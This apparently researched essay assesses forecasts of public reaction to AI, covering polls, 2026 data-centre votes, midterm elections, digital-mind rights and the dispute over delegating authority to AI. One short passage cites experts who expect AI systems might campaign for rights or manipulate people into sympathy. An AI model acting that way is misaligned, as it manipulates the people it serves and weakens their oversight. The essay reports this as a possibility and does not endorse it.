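Forecasting tournaments ask many people for probabilities on precise questions and score the answers. The best-known entrant, the Good Judgment Project led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, entered a tournament that American intelligence agencies began in 2011. Its best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded and updated their forecasts often, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy.

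Muehlhauser points out that most of those questions resolved within one to six months. A tournament would be a good way to forecast next year's poll or whether a bill will pass by June, but it offers much less evidence about whether people will still object to a practice in 25 years.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other experts on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on topics where specialists had no advantage even in the short run.

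If that pattern holds for public opinion, a simple way to test people who claim to know how the public will react over decades is to ask them to forecast the next two annual polls. Those who can't do better than repeating last year's figure probably can't tell us much about the distant future, though doing well on two polls would not prove much.

### AI forecasters

AI systems already forecast many kinds of event well. In 2025, AIA Forecaster matched superforecasters on a benchmark of mixed questions. Researchers have also used language models to predict how people answer surveys and behave in experiments. *Can large language models help predict results* reports that even GPT-4, now an old model, predicted the results of a large behavioural study about as well as a group of human experts.

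Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared two ways of using a model to predict answers to 84 questions about American policy. The real answers came from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 adults, whom the researchers divided into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they had the model answer 20 times as a member of the group and counted the answers. They also asked it to estimate directly what share of the group would choose each answer. The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons.

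The simulated respondents agreed with one another too much. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of AI models as survey respondents, cites similar evidence that simulated samples can match the average human answer but vary too little. This would be a serious fault in a forecast of organised opposition, which often starts with a small and determined minority. If 5% of a population would join a boycott, a simulation in which everyone is moderately uneasy could get average approval right and still miss the boycott.

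Gong and his colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. But they tested whether the model could reproduce public opinion from 2022, and its training data ran to October 2023, so this was not a test of foresight. They acknowledge that the training data may have included summaries of the results.

The same problem makes it hard to test current models on the five technologies. If a model's training text covers Louise Brown's birth, asking it to forecast the public reaction is not a fair test. Researchers could train a model only on text from before July 1978, give it the exact wording of the Harris and Gallup questions, and score its answers. They could repeat this with text from before Dolly and from before the first shipments of modified soya, and compare the model's scores with those of a simple rule such as "most people will answer as they did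 last time".

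## Public reaction to AI so far, compared with what was predicted

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary language. Pollsters had been asking about AI for years, but few respondents had used anything like ChatGPT, so their answers were about as hypothetical as those on test-tube babies before 1978. Most forecasts made before the release were vague. Later ones are easier to check, especially those about the American midterm elections of November 2026.

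### Forecasts before ChatGPT

In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a panel set up by Stanford University warned that misunderstandings about AI could fuel opposition to technologies that might benefit everyone. Richard Godown had said much the same about genetic engineering in 1987. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026. Worry about AI also rose. These figures don't support the panel's theory, although hearing about AI isn't the same as understanding it.

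In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) expected the public to gain influence over AI policy over time, a forecast that has held up better. Their June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans found that 82% thought AI and robots needed careful management. They set no date and no measure of influence, but the state laws and local votes of 2026 suggest that the public's influence is growing.

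The same survey could have misled a forecaster about how age would affect views of AI. Eight years later, adults under 30 used AI more than older adults did and were more likely to expect it to harm society. In the survey, older Americans were less supportive of developing AI. About 85% of those over 73 thought it very important to manage each of the problems listed, such as surveillance and cyberattacks, compared with 40% of those under 38. Young people had also been the most supportive of IVF in 1978, and IVF kept its support, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected AI to become more popular as the young replaced the old.

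Trust also mattered less than research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology had suggested. Zhang and Dafoe found that confidence in the institutions that develop and manage AI did not predict support for developing it.

*Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues, 2019) found that news coverage and tweets about robots were positive overall. Software scored each text by its favourable and unfavourable words, and only about 10% of the tweets fell into a negative group. These findings were a weak basis for any forecast about AI, because people who tweet about robots are probably not typical and most robots then did not threaten office jobs.

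### Forecasts since ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that people would quickly get used to AI, writing that "wonders become routine." Two months earlier, *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, had described a growing backlash, with 20% of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027. The figure and date make this easy to check, but a scenario is only one possible story and has no probability attached.

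Schneier on Security published two other forecasts about the midterms. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* said that AI's place in party politics would "probably depend on unpredictable future events", which almost no result could contradict. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* more boldly predicted that AI would become a key issue for voters. But a "key issue" could mean one that decides votes or one that candidates talk about, and the results for the two were very different.

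Abigail Spanberger won the race for governor of Virginia after linking high electricity bills to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* suggested that other Democrats could copy her.

Some people expected political spending to decide the dispute over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and one of OpenAI's founders. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, recall that the fund then looked ready to "bulldoze through the midterms".

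The Forecasting Research Institute has done the most to collect forecasts with numbers and dates. It questions a panel of experts repeatedly over three years, including about the uptake of AI. According to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, the panel expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%. It also expected 15% of adults to use AI companions by then.

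Both also depend on how fast AI improves, and the experts were far from certain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies. If those warnings are closer to the truth, the forecasts of uptake may be too low.

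### Approval

Pew has asked Americans almost every year how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the results:

| Year | More excited | More concerned | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
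| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

The question was worded slightly differently in 2021, but the answers hardly changed in 2022. Someone who always predicted the previous year's figure for "more concerned" would have been wrong by 14 points in 2023 and by no more than two points in any other year. Predicting another jump of the same size for 2024 would have given a figure 15 points too high.

Worry about AI jumped in the year after ChatGPT's release, when most Americans had not tried it. In 2026, 44% said they used ChatGPT, more than double the share in 2023, so fewer than 22% used it in 2023, when worry rose. Most people were judging something they knew from the news, as were the women who told Harris in 1978 that they wanted more tests of IVF.

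*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys based on random samples and found more negative views than positive ones in all five. The size of the gap depends on the answer options. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. When Ipsos made people choose a side in October 2026, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Negative views still outnumbered positive ones under every wording, which was not true of the polls on stem cells in 2001.

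Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. He takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That is probably right, but the poll doesn't show how large they think the risk is, since a person can be "somewhat concerned" about a danger with a 1% chance.

Many people's approval of AI depends on how companies use it and how fast they develop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow its development but not stop it. In medicine, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. But *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that people were more willing to let AI do particular jobs if a person reviewed its work. Similarly, *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses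 Using AI in Advertising* (Ray, 2026) found that most people disliked AI in advertising but minded it less when it supported creative work than when it replaced people's faces and voices.

American opinion is also a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a question about whether AI was good or bad for humanity. It sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and circumstances, and between 49% and 62% of each group gave a favourable answer. Optimism about science in general was the best predictor of a favourable view, yet average approval was highest in a set of religious and traditional countries where such optimism was not especially high. A company that forecast the world's reaction from American polls would underestimate support for AI, the reverse of Monsanto's mistake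 when it expected Europeans to accept genetically modified crops as Americans had.

Views on AI and work are gloomier. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that pessimism about jobs and inequality was common in a survey of 37 countries.

### Uptake

More than a billion people now use AI. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults said in February 2026 that they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. About a quarter of adults used them every day, and 38% of employed adults used them at work.

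*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) gives a much higher figure. In its May survey, 65% of adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. Three months of growth can't explain a gap that large, so most of it must come from differences in the questions and samples. The 13-point rise in the paper's own figure since early 2025 is more informative than the figure itself.

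Growth in chatbot use may slow, because about seven in ten Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. But people's answers about their future behaviour have been a poor guide to uptake before.

### Does using AI make people like it?

AI has spread quickly even among people who are worried about it. Organ donation shows the reverse pattern, since almost everybody supports it but far fewer people sign up. One explanation for AI's spread is that people judge its effect on society more harshly than its effect on themselves. Pew found that 40% of Americans expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected it to harm them personally. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports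 that 16% expected a positive effect on society and about a quarter expected one for themselves.

The benefits people report from AI are mostly personal. Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots made them more productive, and only 5% said the opposite. Rainie and Anderson found that users were generally positive about their own experience, although 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers and 22% had felt manipulated by it. These personal benefits don't give people a reason to stop worrying about unemployment or what companies do with personal data.

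People may also use AI without having chosen it. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Thompson's point about exit applies here too, so not all of these readers can be counted as accepting AI.

Young adults use AI the most, yet their concern is still rising, which is the best evidence against the idea that familiarity brings approval. It isn't conclusive, because young people may have particular reasons to worry, such as finding a first job, and they might be even more negative if they didn't use AI.

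The national trend also leaves open whether using chatbots makes people less concerned about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans using chatbots rose by 16 points, and the share who were more concerned than excited rose by one point. If starting to use a chatbot made a person 20 percentage points less likely to be in the concerned group, the extra users would have lowered the national figure by only about three points, and a few alarming news stories could have cancelled that out. A 60-point effect would have lowered it by nearly ten points, which would be much harder to miss. The polls are therefore evidence against a large effect, but not against a modest one.

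To measure how using AI affects people's opinions of it, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after they start using it, and compare them with similar people who don't start. Frequent polling can't replace this. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that collects new answers every day about whether AI development should continue. The system can detect a sudden shift in opinion within days, but a daily average doesn't show who changed their mind. Pew is better placed because it surveys a standing panel and could follow individuals from one survey to the next.

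A related argument is that people will accept AI because they see it as unavoidable. Gilbert and Wilson's research suggests that people do come to terms with things they can't change. But Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, found no sign that people in Germany had already come to terms with the AI developments they expected. They asked 1,100 people about 71 possible developments in AI over the next decade, with each person rating 15. How likely a development seemed was unrelated to how good people thought it was. Perceived benefits and risks explained 96% of the differences in how positively people rated the developments, and benefits counted for more. That fits Siegrist's model very closely, but people again gave all the ratings in one sitting.

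### What experts expect

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. In surveys that Pew published in 2025, 76% of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Only 25% of experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public. Zhang and Dafoe had seen signs of this in 2018, when people with degrees in computer science or engineering rated the problems of AI as less important than other people did.

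The experts may know more about the technology, and they may also have more to gain from it. Either way, their feelings are a poor basis for predicting public reaction. A researcher who finds chatbots useful and expects to keep a well-paid job could easily assume that everyone else will come to like them too.

### School bans and state laws

In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. New York had already blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and reversed that decision four months later. The reversal, which looked at the time like people getting used to a new technology, would have been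 a poor basis for predicting the city's 2026 ban.

The law restricts AI companies much more than it restricts their adult customers. Since January 2026, California has required the developers of the most advanced systems to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. From January 2027, New York will require similar reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Congress has passed no comparable law.

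Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, up from 62% in 2024. The figure fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. President Trump took office between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the government rather than AI. The parties are closer on AI itself, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited about it.

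### Data centres on the ballot

Organised opposition has been strongest against data centres. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures about them were put to a vote. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters went against data centres in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, several towns banned data centres outright and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community decided to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

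The record of 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition, because measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. But national opinion leans the same way. In the October Ipsos poll described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres, and even more opposed one in their own community.

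Few forecasters seem to have expected this. Merchant (2026) recalls in *A generative election* that a year or two earlier most people took the expansion of data centres for granted. Merchant is a critic of the industry and was pleased with the results, but investors were surprised too.

These votes are an imperfect measure of opposition to AI. Voters complained about data centres' electricity prices, water, noise and land use, and they might have objected to a steelworks for the same reasons. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can vote against a local data centre without contradicting themselves, because they can stop using a chatbot but can't opt out of a neighbouring building or a higher electricity bill. Europeans similarly couldn't opt out of genetically modified soya when it was unlabelled.

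### AI in the 2026 elections

AI mattered far less when voters chose candidates. In a New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5% of voters called AI or data centres their most important issue, while 22% named the economy. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% of voters called AI the country's most important problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) had described the same pattern, in which people broadly supported regulating AI but ranked it low compared with other issues.

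If all the voters who put AI first had switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would have changed by less than one percentage point. That could decide a very close race, but it can't explain a national landslide like the Democrats' win. Hashim and colleagues argued that AI could still influence people through worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills, which is plausible but very hard to measure.

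Campaign spending gives a different impression. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, so it had a motive to count generously. Hashim and colleagues cite a separate analysis that ranked technology and AI sixth among the topics on which Democrats spent advertising money. But advertisements show what campaign managers, who can be wrong or copy one another, thought would work.

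Within three days of the vote, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, published two different readings of the result. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, wrote that the polling had "proved correct" and that voters hated unchecked AI. The local measures give that claim some support, but the Democrats' victory doesn't, because most of their voters were concerned with other issues.

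### Which forecasts can be scored

| Forecast | Outcome | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford panel, 2016: misunderstandings could fuel opposition | Organised opposition | Opposition came, but largely over bills, water and land |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2020: the public will gain influence over AI policy | Legal permission | Right so far, with no deadline |
| Altman, 2025: wonders will become routine | Uptake | Right for about half of American adults |
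| The same forecast, if it also meant contentment | Approval | No sign of it in the United States |
| Schneier on Security: AI will be a key issue for voters | Organised opposition | Right about advertising, wrong about votes for candidates |
| GZERO Media: AI will be on the ballot, through electricity bills and data centres | Organised opposition | Right |
| Observers, 2025: Leading the Future will dominate the midterms | Organised opposition | Wrong: it lost the only competitive race it entered |
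| Industry groups, October 2026: people don't dislike AI enough to change their votes | Organised opposition | Mostly right about candidates, wrong about data centres |

None of the forecasters in the table gave a probability, so we again can't calculate Brier scores. GZERO did best because it named a grievance that had already moved votes in Virginia. Writers who treated AI as one large issue were right about some parts of the election and wrong about others.

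Several forecasts cannot be judged yet. *AI 2027*'s figure of 20% is for October 2027, and the nearest comparable figure from a year earlier is 3%. Hashim suspects that Congress will pass a strong AI law in the first few months of 2027. He also reports that Goldman Sachs expects temporary bans to affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. The expert panel's forecasts about working hours and AI companions are for 2030. Pew found that about one American in ten used chatbots for emotional support in 2026 and that fewer used them for company, so the accuracy of the companion forecast will depend heavily on what counts as a companion.

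Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* is a forecast for 2028. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has written an AI bill, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party can't wait until 2028 to act. Her essay appeared in the Transformer series *2028: The AI Election*. A forecaster could make that title checkable by predicting what share of voters will name AI as their most important issue when the New York Times and Siena ask again in October 2028.

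## Forecasting acceptance of more advanced AI

About half of American adults now use chatbots, so forecasts for 2028 can draw on opinions of a familiar technology. Forecasts for the 2030s must cover advanced AI, meaning systems that act on their own over long tasks and match or exceed skilled people in many fields. The best systems already do this in some kinds of work, but most people have never given one a week's work or had one decide something important about them.

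### Use, delegation and spread

People can accept AI in one sense and reject it in another. Flanders and Nungsari draw on a 2025 paper by Koenig, who distinguishes whether people will use AI systems themselves, whether they will let them make decisions, and whether they will judge the spread of AI good for society. Without contradicting herself, a woman might let an AI system prepare her tax return, refuse to let one choose her cancer treatment, and think that AI is bad for the country.

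Personal use is a kind of uptake, and a judgement about society is a kind of approval. Delegation is harder to classify because somebody else often does the delegating. A man who lets an AI system manage his savings has delegated that decision himself, but if his local council uses one to rule on his housing benefit, the council has delegated it. Laws and organised opposition need separate forecasts.

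Flanders and Nungsari analysed a survey on whether AI was good or bad for humanity. It measured only people's judgement of AI's effect on society, so a company that used it to forecast sales would repeat the mistake of predicting donor registrations from support for organ donation.

### Comparisons with IVF, modified food and transplants

IVF resembles AI that people choose for their own benefit. Everybody could see whom the treatment helped, and neighbours who disliked it lost nothing. If an AI system found a cure for a sick child, the newspapers would probably treat the family much as they treated the Browns. But unlike those neighbours, an accountant who loses her job because her clients prefer an AI system is harmed by other people's choices. IVF therefore gives some reason to expect that many people will use AI that helps identifiable people, but hardly any reason to expect the public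 to approve of its spread.

Genetically modified food is a better comparison for AI that people can't avoid, such as a system an employer uses to reject job applications. British shoppers bought tomato purée labelled as genetically modified but objected to unlabelled modified soya. A forecaster should ask whether applicants will know they are dealing with AI, and whether they can ask for a person instead. A good system might give applicants a quicker or fairer answer, whereas the soya gave shoppers no benefit. However, AI could also deny applicants a job opportunity, a risk the soya did not pose to shoppers.

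Transplantation is the closest of the five technologies to delegating decisions to AI, because a family that agrees to donate relies on doctors whose judgement it can't check. Americans overwhelmingly supported donation even while many doubted the diagnosis of brain death. But in the week after the Kentucky findings, people left the donor register ten times as fast. Trust in AI decisions might be similarly broad and similarly quick to drop after a scandal.

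But distrust of institutions could also make people more willing to accept AI. Flanders and Nungsari describe a "stewardship pathway", in which people welcome AI because they trust the institutions that govern it, and a "substitution pathway", in which they welcome it because they distrust the people it would replace. They cite Molina and Sundar's research on online content moderation, which found that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI. A defendant who distrusts judges might prefer an AI system, whereas families who distrusted doctors had no reason to donate organs. The survey can't show how common this is, because it included no question about whether people wanted AI to replace any particular institution.

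### British IVF law as a model

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, has proposed Britain's regulation of IVF as an example for AI regulation. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reviews her book *AI Needs You*, which also draws on the space race and the early internet. Of the three, Harding finds the biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s most like today's AI debates, with their fears about corporate influence and what it means to be human. She praises Britain's "careful setting of boundaries and pursuit of consensus", including the licensing of embryo research and the 14-day limit.

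Chesterman objects that fertility treatment had an unusually clear goal, which made it easier to agree on limits to anything beyond that goal. He thinks Harding exaggerates when she calls the British law the most innovative scientific regulation of the century. He also notes how much she attributes to the personal qualities of Mary Warnock and Margaret Thatcher, and how divisive reproductive rights have become in the United States.

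The British record supports a narrower version of Harding's case. Regulation came after the public already approved of IVF, but it probably helped keep the quarrel over embryo research away from the clinics. A bigger problem is how quickly AI changes. Parliament passed its law in 1990, 12 years after the first IVF birth, and a 14-day-old embryo had not changed in that time. By November 2034, 12 years after the release of ChatGPT, few people will still be using the systems of 2022. Harding's model looks more promising for a single use with a clear purpose, such as AI that prescribes drugs, than for AI as a whole.

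### Comparisons with nuclear weapons

Many writers on AI policy prefer to compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works by writers who look for lessons in nuclear technology. These writers point out that both technologies can do great good and great harm and attract rival governments. They also note that AI is software and much harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced wide agreement about its danger. Some add that nuclear history is a single case.

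Hatz defends the comparison because it can be useful even when the two technologies are not much alike. It provides a vocabulary for rivalry between states, examples of plans that failed, and a reminder to politicians that their predecessors took radical ideas seriously, such as the Baruch Plan to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. This is a good defence of the analogy as an aid to policy, but it doesn't help forecasters much, because a forecast by analogy assumes that people will react as they did last time and so depends on close similarity.

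The nuclear history still suggests that an AI disaster might widen the range of laws politicians would consider, but only for a few years. Between 1944 and 1951, according to research that Hatz reviews, governments considered proposals that would normally have seemed extreme, partly because the bomb had made such an impression. Most of the proposals failed as the Cold War set in.

### Where AI differs from all of them

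The same AI system might write a letter, diagnose a rash and help aim a weapon, so anger about one use could spread to the others. The European surveys of the 1990s give some reason to doubt that it will, since people who opposed genetically modified food still supported genetic medicine. Forecasters should therefore predict the reaction to each use separately where they can.

AI also changes quickly. Hatz suggests that the most relevant nuclear comparison may change faster than researchers can study it. Polls have a similar problem, because "AI" meant something different in 2022 than it does now. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has been almost flat since 2023. This might mean that people haven't changed their minds, or that they have got used to older systems while newer ones have alarmed them.

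People also started using AI before most governments had decided what to do about it. IVF came after nine years of argument, and many countries banned human cloning before anyone had used it. More than a billion people now use AI, so a general ban would take away something they already have. This makes a general ban much less likely than the bans on cloning were. Restrictions on particular uses or on future systems would meet less resistance from users.

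Finally, AI systems, unlike soybeans or embryos, can argue about how they should be treated. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) collected experts' views on how AI systems might affect that debate. Some experts thought such systems could campaign for rights or manipulate people into sympathy. Others expected companies to train them not to make such claims, to avoid controversy. If either group is right, public opinion about AI will depend partly on how companies train it.

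### Forecasts about digital minds

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, so that there is something it feels like to be that system. The median expert saw a 40% chance that one would exist by 2040. Caviola and Saad then asked the experts to assume that this had happened, through machine learning, and to predict how people in countries with digital minds would react ten years later. About 50 of them answered these questions:

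| Prediction for ten years after the first digital mind | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Share of citizens who will believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| Share who will think they should have basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Share who will think they should also have civil rights, such as owning themselves | 30% |
| Chance that their rights will be among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |

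The experts disagreed widely. On the last question, the middle half of their answers spanned almost 59 percentage points. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds important.

These forecasts may never be checkable. There is no agreed test for subjective experience, so people who disagreed about whether a system was conscious would also disagree about when the ten years began. A calendar date would solve this problem. It would also cover a political fight over AI rights that starts because enough people believe digital minds exist, even if none do.

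The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has asked American adults whether sentient AI already exists. In late 2021, 18% of 1,232 respondents thought it did, according to *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022). Three years later the figure was 17%, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). ChatGPT, which could hold a fluent conversation, appeared between the two surveys, but it doesn't seem to have convinced many people that AI can feel. For the experts' 60% forecast to come true, later systems will have to persuade people with something more than fluent conversation.

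The same surveys found that support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 66% in 2024. Measured support depends heavily on who answers. In 2024 the researchers asked the same questions of a second sample from Prolific, a website where academics often recruit volunteers, and only 57% of them supported the ban. The nine-point gap between the samples is slightly larger than the change over three years.

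### A test of forecasters

The 2021 survey also tested how well people predict opinion on unfamiliar questions about AI. In March 2022, before the results came out, Pauketat's team asked forecasters on Metaculus to guess five of them:

| Answer from American adults, late 2021 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI could possibly be sentient one day | 39% | 35% |
| AI may harm future generations | 66% | 69% |
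| Supports a global ban on developing sentient AI | 24% | 58% |
| Supports legal rights for sentient AI | 15% | 37% |
| AI welfare is among the world's most important social issues | 4% | 30% |

The forecasters did well on the first two questions and very badly on the others. Part of the error arises because, on every question except the first, the researchers left out people who chose "no opinion". Including them lowers support for a ban to about 48% and support for legal rights to about 32%, but the forecasts were still far too low.

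The wording probably explains more. People tend to agree with statements put to them by an interviewer, and the researchers counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. The three in ten Americans who agreed that the welfare of robots is among the world's most important issues probably did not all believe it, since fewer than one voter in 200 named AI or data centres as the most important issue in 2026. The forecasters may have estimated fairly well how much people cared about AI welfare but misjudged how they would answer this survey.

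The institute's own researchers had also predicted each answer, giving a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing it. The ranges contained 53 of 77 answers, or 69%, whereas well-calibrated ranges would have contained about 62. The researchers underestimated 18 answers and overestimated six. Although they knew the subject far better than most people, they expected the public to care less about AI than its answers suggested.

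### Rights for AI and the quarrel over embryos

Embryo research is a closer comparison for digital minds than IVF treatment, because the argument over it was about what an embryo is. That argument quietened after 2007, when scientists learned to make cells similar to embryonic stem cells without using embryos. Developers might similarly avoid much of the argument about digital minds if AI without subjective experience can do the same work. Some of Caviola and Saad's experts made the related point that a pause on creating digital minds would sacrifice little.

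On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned of the risks of giving AI systems rights or legal personhood and asked that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force stay under human control, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026). He was concerned that such rights would obscure human responsibility, as Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports.

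The pope was making a moral argument, not a prediction. It may be a poor guide to what Catholics will think, since most American Catholics favoured IVF in 1978 although their church condemned it. On AI rights, though, most Americans with an opinion already agreed with him. Only 37% of them supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2021, and 38% did in 2023.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

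In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about delegating authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and believe that in many cases people should. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They argue that it would likewise be irrational for people to keep control of disaster prevention if AI did it better than anyone.

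Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that it trained its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

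Forecasters need Amodei's distinction whatever they think of the dispute, because people may delegate many tasks to AI and still refuse to be governed by it. But the two could become hard to tell apart. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics any more. If that happened, people would have lost control without having voted to give it up.

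The argument from self-driving cars suggests a forecast that people will hand over decisions once AI makes better ones than they do, although most of the dispute was about what people ought to do. The experiments that Flanders and Nungsari review give this forecast mixed support. Some found that people lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than humans on average. Others found that people prefer algorithms for some tasks. People resist algorithms more when a task seems to need intuition, and patients resist medical AI when they think it will overlook what is unusual about them. A safety record may therefore persuade people more slowly than engineers expect, and one widely reported death could affect acceptance more than the statistics do.

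Mills also reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing decisions to AI will feed the backlash against it. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, had just argued in an interview that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". One interview is weak evidence of a campaign, but it shows how easily a politician can use the subject.

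### A worked forecast

The following forecast illustrates the method, and nobody should rely on its numbers. The forecast question is whether 42% or fewer of American adults will say they are "more concerned than excited" about the growing use of AI in daily life, in the last survey with this item that the Pew Research Center publishes by 31 December 2031. If Pew publishes no such survey in 2031 or changes the wording, the forecast is void. The share was 52% in 2026, so it would have to fall by at least ten percentage points in about five years. The survey item measures how people judge the spread of AI, not whether they use it or let it make decisions.

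The next step is to find comparable cases. For six contested technologies, pollsters repeated a question often enough to show whether approval rose by ten points or more in roughly the first five years:

| Technology and place | First survey | Rise of ten points? |
|---|---|---|
| IVF for married couples, Australia | 1981 | No |
| Insect-protected crops, United States | 1992 | No |
| Modified food, European Union | 1996 | No |
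| Human cloning, United States | 2001 | No |
| Animal cloning, United States | 2001 | No |
| Embryonic stem cell research, United States | 2002 | Yes, from 52% to 64% |

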